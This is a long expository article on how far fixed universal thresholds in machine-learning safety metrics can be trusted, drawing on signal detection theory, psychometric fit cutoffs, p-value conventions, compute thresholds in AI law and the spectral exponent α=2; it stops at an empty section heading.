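# How much trust fixed universal thresholds deserve in safety-relevant machine learning metrics

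## What is a safety threshold, and what makes one universal?

A safety threshold in machine learning is a value of some measurement at which people start to treat a model differently. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a training process sets. Nobody can tell whether a model is safe by reading its weights, so developers, researchers and regulators measure something else about it and set a threshold. A model on one side of the threshold counts as acceptable or falls outside a law, while a model on the other side needs more testing, stronger safeguards or a halt.

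A metric is a number computed from a model, its outputs or its training to assess the model's safety or quality. A threshold is the value of a metric at which a judgement or a duty changes. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold more narrowly, as a point fixed in advance above which a system needs additional safeguards. That definition fits company and government policy but leaves out metrics for which lower values are worse.

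Many metrics are proxies, meaning that they stand in for something nobody can measure directly. For example, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is fairly easy to count, and it can serve as a proxy for the chance that the model will contribute to a disaster. A threshold on a proxy can produce false alarms, which flag safe models, and misses, which pass unsafe ones.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses a simplified medical example to explain why both mistakes occur. Doctors check for glaucoma by measuring eye pressure. Suppose healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so a threshold at 30 will flag some healthy eyes and pass some diseased ones. Lowering it to 20 catches more disease but also flags more healthy eyes. Only a better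 measurement, with less overlap between the two groups, reduces one error without increasing the other.

The share of flagged cases that are real depends on the base rate, which for AI is the share of models in a population that have the problem. When the problem is rare, even a test that seems accurate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a plastic-explosives detector that would catch 95% of bombs in luggage and wrongly flag 5% of other bags. In ordinary airport use, it would have raised about 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found.

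A threshold is universal if its users expect it to hold for all models of a broad kind, without being reset for each architecture (the design of the network), task or year. Such a threshold is appealing because it is easy to state and check, and because a developer cannot quietly adjust it to make its own model look better.

### Four families of threshold

The spectral exponent, written α, is the slope of a power law that researchers fit to the largest eigenvalues of a layer's weight matrix (roughly, the strengths of its dominant patterns). The threshold usually quoted is 2. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, call it a "hard cutoff" and read lower values as overfitting, meaning the layer has fitted its training data at the expense of new cases. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) also gives about 2 as the practical optimum.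 Papers agree less on the upper end. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) puts well-trained models between 2 and 4, while *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), whose team used α to check successive versions of its own language model, gives a range of 2 to 6.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), if a weather model forecasts a 70% chance of rain on several days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and evaluators who want a single limit for it often choose 5%.

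Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, which describe abilities such as giving real help towards a biological weapon. The developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model reaches the threshold. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, calls this the most common type of threshold in company safety frameworks. Testing against a written description requires a number, so developers also pick an indicator score, such as 50% on a set of tasks, and use it as evidence of whether the model has the ability.

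*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Lawmakers are the main users of this measure. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10^26.

### Filter, trigger and verdict

These numbers do different jobs, and a threshold that does one of them well may do another badly.

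A filter picks out models for a closer look. Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute only as a filter. It should bring a model to a regulator's attention, after which evaluations and risk assessments inform the choice of safeguards. It makes sense for a filter to flag models freely, because a false alarm leads only to an evaluation that finds nothing, while a model that the filter misses may get no further scrutiny. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute threshold can overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign capabilities, while missing smaller models that are harmful.

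A trigger is a threshold that starts a duty when it is crossed. *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the consolidated text published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not that particular model is dangerous. Companies therefore need to know in advance whether their model will cross the threshold, which favours a metric they can calculate before training over one that tracks the danger more closely but is available only later.

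A threshold used as a verdict settles whether a model is safe or well trained. Someone uses it this way when they treat an α of 1.8 as proof that a layer has overfitted, or release a model solely because it scored 48%, below a threshold of 50%. If either judgment is wrong, no later step corrects it. Even a verdict that seems careful can be weak. Swets and colleagues describe a company that screened employees for HIV at a base rate of 0.3% and followed each positive result with a more conclusive test. An employee who tested positive on both still had only a 13% chance of being infected.

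Specialists seem to distinguish between these uses in a similar way. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with statements about thresholds from −2 to 2. Using training compute to find systems that need further scrutiny scored 0.68. The statement that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk scored 1.20. Support for capability thresholds was strongest when crossing one meant adding safeguards (1.21), and weaker for deciding whether to deploy a system (0.79) or pause its development (0.50).

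### Why the best threshold depends on its setting

An evaluator who knows roughly how a metric behaves in healthy and faulty models can use signal detection theory, which grew out of work on noisy electronic signals in the 1950s, to place the threshold where errors do the least harm. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates the difficulty with airport baggage screening. Missing a bomb is catastrophic and a false alarm only annoys a passenger, so screeners have reason to open a bag on slight suspicion. But almost no bags contain bombs, which is a reason to require strong evidence.

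The rule that balances the two works with a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a given reading is in a faulty model than in a healthy one. A ratio of 5 means that the reading turns up five times as readily among faulty models. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of passing the model exceeds the expected cost of flagging it, that is, when

(probability that it is faulty) × (cost of a miss) > (probability that it is healthy) × (cost of a false alarm).

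By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is faulty equal the odds before the test, base rate / (1 − base rate), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting that in and rearranging gives the rule. Flag the model when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × ((1 − base rate) / base rate).

Each cost is the extra loss compared with a correct decision. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to estimate the absolute cost of a disaster.

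Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of models have the problem, the required likelihood ratio is 1/20 × 9, or 0.45, so the evaluator should flag a model even if its reading is somewhat more typical of healthy models. If 1% have the problem, the required ratio is 1/20 × 99, or 4.95, and a model with the same reading should pass, even though the metric and how bad each error is have not changed.

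To see how this affects the threshold, imagine a metric that averages 0 in healthy models and 2 in faulty ones, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The best thresholds are as follows.

| Base rate | Required likelihood ratio | Best threshold on the metric | Healthy models flagged | Faulty models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 27% | 8% |
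| 1% | 4.95 | 1.80 | 4% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 49.95 | 2.96 | 0.2% | 83% |

An evaluator who sets the threshold at 0.60 and keeps it for a population with a 1% base rate will incur about 2.4 times as much weighted error as one who moves it to 1.80. The lower threshold catches more faulty models, but its extra false alarms add over three times as much weighted error as those catches remove. The last column shows that when the problem is rare enough, even the best threshold on a mediocre metric misses most of the faulty models, although misses are weighted 20 times as heavily as false alarms, so the remedy there is a better metric.

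Kaivanto and Steel (2019) conclude that, for scientific evidence in general, nobody can set a threshold by weighing the harms of error without also considering base rates. A metric that is already a trustworthy probability seems to be an exception. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through a model that estimates a patient's risk of ovarian cancer. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer serious harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one and 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers that percentage by 80 points, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. The calculation needs no separate base rate because the model's probability already includes it. A spectral exponent, a test score or a count of operations is not a probability of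 harm, so setting a threshold for any of these requires adding the base rate separately.

Even for the same patients, the best threshold can change a lot depending on how bad each kind of error is judged to be. A threshold of 31% produces the fewest total errors, but choosing it on that basis implicitly treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. It misses 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at the 6% threshold, but wrongly flags 15% of benign tumours instead of 39%. Wynants and colleagues conclude that there is usually no universally optimal threshold, and they recommend reporting a model's performance at several.

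Some fixed thresholds are still reasonable. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticises using a single 3% risk threshold for cancers whose investigations differ in cost, harm and benefit, but accepts that a fixed threshold may be adequate when there is no evidence for an alternative. Much of AI safety probably lacks that evidence too, at least for filters.

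### When a threshold transfers

A threshold transfers if it has about the same meaning and error rates in a new setting as in the one where it was set. This requires four conditions, which must hold more tightly when the threshold is used to give a verdict than when it is used as a filter.

People must measure the metric the same way in both places. This condition easily fails for calibration error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that expected calibration error (ECE) falls as the number of test examples grows, even if the model's calibration doesn't change. A model that fails a 5% limit could therefore pass it when tested on more data.

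A universal threshold also needs a metric that means the same thing in every case it applies to. Training compute is useful because it has correlated with capability, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that developers may now be able to build high-risk systems with less compute than people once believed. Two models trained with 10^25 operations in different years can have quite different abilities, even if both counts are exact.

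For a threshold to carry over to a new setting, healthy models must show the same spread of values there. A heart rate of 130 beats a minute is normal in a young baby and alarming in a resting adult, although the monitor measures the same thing in both. Similarly, Prakash and Martin treat α's upper limit of 5 to 6 as looser than its lower limit of 2 because the upper limit can depend on a weight matrix's aspect ratio, the ratio of its long side to its short side. If the healthy range shifts and the threshold stays fixed, the false alarm rate changes even though nothing is wrong with any of the models.

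Finally, base rates and the consequences of errors must be similar wherever the threshold is used. A test can have the same error rates in a new population and still need a different threshold. Manufacturers chose the thresholds for early HIV tests when the tests screened donated blood, and didn't change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates in the groups tested ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, if the consequences of errors are held constant, the best likelihood ratio for the threshold ranges from about 3,000 in the lowest-risk group to nearly 1 among the clinic visitors. Three widely used tests had thresholds at likelihood ratios between 0.40 and 1.20. Such lenient thresholds are easy to defend for donated blood, because a false alarm wastes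 a pint while a miss can infect a patient, but they are much harder to defend for diagnosing low-risk people.

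## What would justify using one number for every model?

Someone who applies one number to every model assumes, usually without checking, that the conditions for transfer hold. The strongest support for that assumption is a mathematical proof that the number is best under stated assumptions. A simulation or measurement on a reference set of models gives weaker support, and an agreement among people who find a shared number useful gives weaker support still. The weakest support is that the number suited the systems in use when somebody wrote it down.

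### A proof: 4/√3 for noisy matrices

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, prove which threshold is optimal for a common problem in data analysis. An analyst has a large table of numbers, such as gene activity across many patients, in which random noise obscures a few real patterns. Linear algebra can split any such table, or matrix, into components, each with a strength called its singular value. (Squaring a weight matrix's singular values gives, up to scaling, the eigenvalues to which researchers fit α.) The analyst keeps the components whose singular values exceed a threshold and drops the rest, aiming to get as close as possible to the real patterns, measured by squared error.

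For a square matrix, the threshold comes from comparing two costs. Scale the matrix so that noise alone would produce singular values between 0 and 2, and suppose a real pattern has strength x, with x above 1. In a very large matrix the noise inflates that strength, so the analyst sees x + 1/x. Dropping the component loses the pattern, which costs x² in squared error. Keeping it lets in the noise mixed up with the pattern, which costs 2 + 3/x². The costs are equal when

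x² = 2 + 3/x², which gives x = √3.

A pattern of strength √3 appears in the data at √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, or about 2.309. Multiplying this threshold by √n σ converts it to the original units, where n is the length of a side and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the limit of large matrices, no other fixed threshold does better, whatever the strengths of the patterns, and the analyst doesn't need to know how many patterns there are.

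Rectangular matrices need a different constant. If β is the short side divided by the long side, and n is now the long side, the best threshold is λ(β) × √n σ, where

λ(β) = √( 2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)) ).

This gives 2.309 when β is 1 and about 1.76 when β is 0.25. The table below uses the paper's formulas to show what happens when an analyst ignores shape. The last two columns give the worst-case error as a multiple of its value at the best threshold.

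| Side ratio β | Largest singular value from noise alone | Best threshold | Worst-case error using 2.309 | Worst-case error using 2.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.309 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.979 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.758 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.582 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Sourav Chatterjee proposed 2.02 as a universal threshold for matrices of every shape and for a much wider range of problems. It is the best choice only when β is near 0.55, but it performs better on long, thin matrices than 2.309, which is provably best for square ones. A threshold proven optimal in one setting may therefore perform badly in a similar one.

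The threshold also assumes that the noise in each entry is independent and equally strong, that the real patterns are few, and that the matrix is large. In Gavish and Donoho's simulations, the theory predicted errors well even for quite small matrices, but it became inaccurate when a 50-by-50 matrix contained four patterns. An analyst who has checked these assumptions can rely on the threshold, but only to decide whether keeping a component will reduce squared error. Coverage guarantees, which limit how often a model's set of candidate answers leaves out the right one, also rest on proofs.

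If the analyst doesn't know the noise level, the threshold for a square matrix is 2.858 times the median singular value in the data. The analyst can reuse this formula on other datasets but has to recompute the threshold for each one.

### What "universality" means in random matrix theory

In random matrix theory, the study of matrices with random entries, a limit law is called universal if it doesn't depend on the details of how the entries are distributed. If you fill a large matrix with independent random numbers that have mean 0 and variance 1, then divide every entry by √n, the histogram of singular values approaches the same curve whether the numbers come from a bell curve or from coin flips that give +1 or −1. That curve runs from 1 − √β to 1 + √β. The central limit theorem is a more familiar example, in which the sum of many small independent quantities tends towards a bell curve,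 almost regardless of how each quantity is distributed.

This kind of universality still depends on the matrix's shape, since the curve changes with β. The entries must also be independent, and very large entries must be rare enough (the fourth moment must be finite) for the largest singular value to settle at the end of the curve. Training adjusts a network's weights together, so there is no general reason to expect a trained weight matrix to meet these conditions. A departure from the curve can indicate that training has put structure into the matrix. But the law describes matrices without structure, so it can't be used to judge whether that structure is good.

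Even where the law holds exactly, it doesn't determine a threshold. Noise alone in a square matrix produces singular values only up to 2, so anything higher must contain a real pattern, but keeping everything above 2 doesn't minimize the error. A pattern of strength 1 shows up right at 2, and the noise distorts it so badly that keeping it adds 5 to the squared error, while dropping it adds 1. The best threshold also depends on what the analyst does next. Soft thresholding subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and drops those that would fall below zero. Gavish and Donoho find that the best amount to subtract is exactly 2. With the same noise and limit law, the best threshold is 2.309 if the kept values are left unchanged.

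A universal spectrum doesn't guarantee a universal error either. For some kinds of noise, including coin flips, the squared error can depend on which entries a pattern occupies as well as on how strong it is. Gavish and Donoho extend their theorem to such noise by assuming that the patterns point in random directions. Universality therefore can't justify a threshold for model quality, such as an α of 2, without a separate argument that connects the spectrum to quality.

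### A simulation: fit indices in psychology

Most metrics have no theorem that justifies a particular threshold. Researchers can instead generate cases whose right answer they already know and look for a value that separates the good cases from the bad. Psychologists have decades of experience with thresholds of this kind.

A psychologist who believes that 15 questions measure three traits can express that belief as a structural equation model and check how well it reproduces the correlations in people's answers. Fit indices summarise the result. The comparative fit index (CFI) rises towards 1 as the fit improves, while the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) falls towards 0. In 1999 Hu and Bentler simulated data from a model with three correlated traits and five questions for each trait, then fitted some correct models and some that left out real connections. A CFI of at least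 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06 separated the correct models from the incorrect ones reasonably well.

Hu and Bentler warned about the limits of these values, but most users seem to have overlooked the warnings. Their article had more than 95,000 citations by 2023 (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023, *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*). Researchers, reviewers and journal editors came to apply the same values to all kinds of models.

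Marsh, Hau and Wen (2004) point out in *In search of golden rules* that, even in the original simulation, many of the deliberately wrong models fitted well enough to deserve a pass under the new thresholds. Suppose a wrong model has a true CFI of 0.96. A small sample might give 0.94, and the model fails. A large sample will give a value very close to 0.96, and it passes. The chance of rejecting these wrong models therefore fell as the sample grew, which is the opposite of what a test should do. The indices were better at comparing related models than at judging a single model.

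The thresholds are even harder to justify outside the original setting. Hu and Bentler simulated mistakes that involve connections between traits, which a model with only one trait cannot contain. Groskurth and colleagues also review evidence that the indices depend on much besides mistakes in the model, including sample size, the number of questions and the method of estimation. For example, a wrong model's RMSEA tends to look worse when the questions measure their traits more precisely, so a less precise questionnaire can pass the threshold when a more precise one with the same flaw fails.

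Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf responded by repeating Hu and Bentler's procedure for each new model. Boivin, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) explain the steps in *A tutorial on evaluating confirmatory factor analysis with lavaan and dynamic*. The software takes the psychologist's fitted model, adds one plausible missing connection, and generates 500 datasets from this altered version. It fits the original model to them and finds the index value that would flag at least 95% of these fits as wrong. It then generates data from the original model and looks for a value that would pass 95% of the correct fits. Sometimes no value separates the two groups acceptably, so the index can't be used to decide whether that model is correct. A fixed threshold hides this because it always gives a pass or a fail.

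The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Boivin and colleagues tested a 13-item questionnaire about academic goals on data from 527 students. The model's fit was mostly satisfactory by the fixed thresholds, but it failed the recomputed ones. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, 2023) evaluated models from 34 studies that had reported enough detail to recompute the thresholds, all from a leading assessment journal. Only about 14% of the models fitted well by CFI, and about 14% did by RMSEA.

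Recomputing a threshold still requires choices. Goretzko and colleagues also tried a rival method based only on how correct models behave. Its average RMSEA limit was 0.024, compared with 0.053 for McNeish and Wolf's method, and no model passed. Tailored thresholds also tend to become stricter as samples grow, and they seem to work reasonably well only for samples of roughly 300 to 700 people. McNeish and Wolf (2024), in *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models*, acknowledge that existing methods cover only a narrow range of models.

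A threshold derived from simulations is good evidence for cases that resemble those simulations. For other cases it is a hypothesis, and failing it is a reason to look more closely. Some applied researchers now work this way. For example, *Construct validation of HER-WELL*, which tests a wellness questionnaire for women, does not use the conventional values on their own. A threshold derived from a collection of neural networks calls for the same caution, and should come with a description of the collection so that users can tell whether their own model resembles the networks in it.

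### A convention: p < 0.05

A shared number can be useful even if nobody thinks it is the right one. The best-known example is the threshold for statistical significance, which in many fields is a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who introduced the 0.05 threshold, understood that it was arbitrary.

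*Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposed lowering the p-value threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two values "suggestive". The main argument is based on base rates, since psychology experiments may test only one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. If researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, about 50 of the 1,000 false ones will come out as significant at a threshold of 0.05. Even if the studies detect all 100 true effects, a third of the significant results are wrong. At 0.005, only about 5 false hypotheses come out as significant, and the share of significant results that are wrong drops to about 5%.

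Under the stricter threshold, a typical study would also need a sample about 70% larger to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Benjamin and colleagues think the larger samples are worthwhile, partly because of earlier replication results. When researchers repeated published psychology experiments, about half of the results with p below 0.005 held up, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

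Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, agree that a universal 0.05 is undesirable but see no reason to replace it with another universal number. (Their "alpha" is the significance threshold, not the spectral exponent.) They doubt that anyone knows the base rate well enough, or even knows whether it should describe a whole discipline or one researcher. Larger samples would leave less money for repeating earlier studies, and would favour student volunteers over hard-to-recruit people such as patients with rare conditions. They note that the difference in replication rates has a p-value of 0.015, so the proposed rule would class it as only suggestive. They want researchers to choose a threshold for each study and defend it before collecting data, and they quote Fisher's statement that "No scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" in support.

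Benjamin and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on the base rate, the number of hypotheses and the relative cost of errors. They would not change the much stricter thresholds in genetics (5 × 10^-8) and particle physics (about 3 × 10^-7). Lakens and colleagues reply that geneticists still hold the overall false positive rate at 5% and use the smaller number only to correct for testing so many hypotheses; 0.05 divided by a million tests is 5 × 10^-8. The remaining disagreement is over whether a consistent benchmark helps readers enough to outweigh the errors it causes in studies it doesn't suit.

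A conventional threshold prevents researchers from choosing a cutoff after seeing their results, and it lets readers know what the label "significant" means. Only the second benefit requires everyone to use the same number. Lakens and colleagues would get the first by having researchers commit to a threshold in advance and letting reviewers examine the choice.

The first benefit is probably more important for AI safety. Developers could get it while using different numbers, as long as each commits to its own before testing. But each developer would then have a reason to pick a lenient threshold, so someone outside the company would need to review the choice. A common number avoids that problem and is a reasonable basis for a reporting duty, but agreement on it is not evidence that models on one side of it are safe.

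### An anchor: the systems of the day

Some thresholds began as descriptions of existing systems. Someone found where the worrying ones fell on a scale and drew a line there or slightly above. The limits on training compute in AI law are partly of this kind. The US government set an earlier threshold like this in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of computers above a certain processing speed. It had to raise that limit repeatedly as ordinary machines caught up with the supercomputers the limit was meant to control.

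An anchored threshold can miss dangerous systems and flag harmless ones at the same time. Suppose a system needs 100 units of computing to acquire some dangerous ability, and a regulator sets the limit at 100. If better methods halve the requirement every year, 12.5 units will be enough after three years, and the limit will miss every dangerous system that uses between 12.5 and 100. If developers also double the computing they use each year, the successor to a harmless, specialised system that took 15 units at the start will take 120, and the limit will flag it. The regulator can't fix both errors just by changing the number, since raising it would let more dangerous systems through and lowering it would flag more harmless ones.

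A conventional threshold can stay in use after the conditions it suited have changed. Benjamin and colleagues observe that many more scientists now test many more hypotheses than in Fisher's time, possibly with much lower odds of success. If the odds are lower, a larger share of the discoveries that pass the 0.05 significance threshold are false than in the past, even though the threshold is defined the same way.

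Anchoring a threshold to the largest existing systems makes sense only for alerting a regulator to systems that go beyond what people have experience with. The threshold can serve as that filter if someone has the authority and the duty to move it as experience grows. It doesn't justify treating every system below it as safe, because the systems used to set it provide no information about what later developers would achieve with smaller ones.

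## Where does the claim that a spectral exponent of 2 marks a well-trained layer come from?

The claim that a well-trained layer has a spectral exponent (α) of 2 comes from an analogy with a special kind of random matrix, backed by measurements on published networks. Nobody has proved that a well-trained layer must have this exponent. Charles Martin, a consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, developed the original theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) restate the theory in *SETOL* and try to derive its results from physics. Martin also maintains WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that measures α.

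### Measuring α

A layer's weights form a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M. The analyst computes the correlation matrix

X = WᵀW / N

and finds its M eigenvalues, whose average equals the average squared weight.

Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, so their spectrum follows the universal noise curve described earlier, which is called the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. In terms of eigenvalues, and for weights with variance σ², it runs from

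λ₋ = σ²(1 − √(M/N))² to λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

and stops sharply at both ends. Analysts treat eigenvalues above λ₊ as a sign of structure, with a small margin because the largest noise eigenvalue varies a little in a finite matrix.

Training usually stretches the histogram to the right, and α describes how quickly the tail thins out. In a power-law tail, the density of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^(−α). Doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter if α is 2 and to an eighth if α is 3. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues.

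The analyst has to decide where the tail starts. Call that eigenvalue λ_min, and let k be the number of eigenvalues above it. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_min),

where the sum covers those k eigenvalues.

Suppose a toy layer has eigenvalues 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the tail starts at 1, the sum is ln 6 + ln 4 + ln 3 + ln 2, or 4.97, and α is 1 + 4/4.97, about 1.80. If the tail starts at 2, the sum is ln 3 + ln 2 + ln 1.5, or 2.20, and α is 1 + 3/2.20, about 2.37. With a threshold of 2, the layer counts as overfitted in the first case and healthy in the second, although its weights are the same. With so few eigenvalues, the result also depends on whether k includes λ_min, the eigenvalue where the tail starts. Including it raises α to 2.01 and 2.82, so the layer counts as healthy in both cases.

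Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, so the counting rule no longer matters, but sampling error shrinks slowly. The standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√k, where k is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. When α is 2 and k is 100, the standard error is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1 reliably.

The choice of starting point matters at any size. WeightWatcher chooses it with a standard method from Aaron Clauset and colleagues. The method fits α from many possible starting points and measures the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance) for each. It then keeps the starting point with the smallest distance. Martin and Hinrichs give the example of a layer of VGG19, an image-recognition network, in which two starting points fit almost equally well, and they say such near-ties are not uncommon.

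### Where 2 and 6 come from

Martin and Mahoney noticed that layers in good networks tend to have heavy-tailed eigenvalue distributions. On their theory, training concentrates what a network has learned in a small number of large eigenvalues. This limits how much the network fits noise, much as deliberate regularization does, even if the developer adds none. Lower values of the exponent α mean this process has gone further.

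To turn this idea into numerical ranges, they compared trained layers with matrices of independent random numbers drawn from a Pareto distribution. In that distribution, the density near x falls off as x^(−(μ+1)), so a small μ produces more extreme entries. For an infinitely large matrix, Martin and Hinrichs give the relation

α = μ/2 + 1.

The variance of the entries becomes infinite when μ drops to 2, which corresponds to α = 2. The next boundary is at μ = 4, where the fourth moment becomes infinite. The formula gives α = 3 there, but in simulated matrices of realistic size the fitted α can reach 6, depending on the matrix's shape.

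| Fitted α | μ in the comparison matrix | Usual reading of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Below 2 | Overfitted |
| 2 to 6 | 2 to 4 | Healthy, and better towards 2 |
| Above 6 | Above 4 | Undertrained |

The upper threshold of 6 therefore comes from simulations of finite matrices. Martin and Hinrichs call a value above 6 "uninformative" for matrices of the size they simulated, because a tail that steep leaves little to measure. This is a weaker claim than the one they make elsewhere, that the layer is undertrained.

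The lower threshold corresponds to a real mathematical boundary for matrices whose entries follow a Pareto distribution. The individual weights of trained networks almost always fit a Laplace distribution instead, which has far fewer extreme values. The heavy tail in their eigenvalues comes from correlations between weights. Martin and Hinrichs use Pareto matrices as a guide and warn that the analogy sometimes fails.

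They also defend the threshold more directly, arguing that a power law with α below 2 has infinite variance, which makes it harder for the layer to absorb anything more. But the variance is already infinite for any α up to 3, while the mean becomes infinite at 2. The argument can be repaired by using the mean instead, because the mean eigenvalue equals the average squared weight, and an infinite average squared weight corresponds to the boundary at a μ of 2. Both versions still assume an infinite tail. A real layer has finitely many eigenvalues, so its mean and variance are finite whatever its α, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect an abrupt change at 2.

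The rest of the support is observational. Martin and Hinrichs draw on surveys of tens of thousands of layers from thousands of pretrained networks. In large, well-trained networks, 80–90% of layers have an α between 2 and 6, and the best open models rarely have a layer below 2. This shows what is normal in good networks but doesn't give the threshold's error rates, because a survey of good networks can't show how many overfitted layers also fall between 2 and 6. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that the theory grew out of the best available models and may be biased towards them.

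They also describe several ways a layer's α can fall below 2. One is a "correlation trap", a stray large eigenvalue that can appear when, for example, the learning rate is too high. To look for traps, WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of the weight matrix, which destroys the correlations but keeps the individual weights, then checks for eigenvalues that still lie well above λ₊. A trap can distort the tail and produce a misleading α, though some traps seem harmless.

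Another possible cause is a failure elsewhere in the network. All the layers of the language model Falcon-40b had an α between 2 and 6, whereas Llama-65b had many layers above 6 and a few below 2. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that Llama's layers below 2 were compensating for layers above 6 that had learned too little. The comparison doesn't test whether these ranges are valid, because it uses them to identify the faulty layers.

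From this evidence, Martin and Hinrichs claim that an α of 2 appears to mark the ideal state of a layer, "independent of the training data, model architecture, and training procedure". This is a much stronger claim than that 2 is a useful warning level.

### What SETOL derives, assumes and observes

SETOL stands for "semi-empirical theory of learning". It follows a practice from nuclear physics and quantum chemistry, in which researchers derive the form of an equation from theory and take some of its values from measurements.

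The argument begins with a student–teacher model that physicists developed to study learning, with the trained layer as the teacher. Martin and Hinrichs imagine every possible student layer with a similar spectrum and define the teacher's quality as its average overlap with those students. For very large layers, they use a known result about random matrices to write that average as a sum over the teacher's largest eigenvalues. This part is a derivation, although it uses approximations standard in physics and treats each layer in isolation.

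It also needs three assumptions about the layer. Everything that helps the network handle new data must lie in the directions of the largest eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues must multiply to 1 after a standard rescaling, as 4, 2, 1/2 and 1/4 do. Two quantities inside the average must vary independently. Martin and Hinrichs make this last assumption "purely for mathematical convenience" and have not tested it.

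The analyst must then choose a formula for the shape of the tail. For an α of 2, Martin and Hinrichs pick one that makes the square of a layer's quality roughly proportional to its largest eigenvalue. They then suppose, for illustration, that the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue varies as 1/α, and arrive at

log(quality) ∝ 1/α.

The formula reproduces the empirical rule that a lower α is better, but it has no turning point, so a layer with an α of 1.5 scores higher than one with an α of 2. Martin and Hinrichs apply the formula only at 2 and above, so the threshold is a restriction on its use rather than a result derived from it. They conjecture that an α of about 2 is a condition for ideal learning, and they say that SETOL alone does not require quality to peak there.

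SETOL's main new evidence comes from a second way to decide where the tail starts. The analyst starts with the largest eigenvalue and includes successively smaller ones until the product of all those included falls to 1. Martin and Hinrichs report that when α is near 2, this method and the power-law fit start the tail at almost the same place, both in a small three-layer network and in many layers of large published models. They also report that accuracy begins to decline just past the point where the two agree.

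This agreement is probably the best reason to think that 2 is more than a convention, because the two starting points come from different calculations. But it depends on the rescaling rule. Doubling every weight leaves α unchanged while multiplying each eigenvalue by 4, which changes the product.

Work on simpler networks gives a reason to doubt that one exponent could be ideal for every task. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyse the training of two kinds of shallow network. One kind learns to imitate a target whose i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ set by the researchers. Eigenvalues that fall off this way have a power-law exponent α of 1 + 1/γ, so a network that copied the target perfectly would have an α of 2 if γ were 1, but 1.5 if γ were 2.

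The same study supports the broader theory, though. Defilippis and colleagues split a network's error into underfitting, overfitting and approximation, and link each part to the spectrum of the trained weights. Their calculations apply some equations beyond the conditions under which they have been proved, but the results closely match numerical experiments.

### Are the tails power laws at all?

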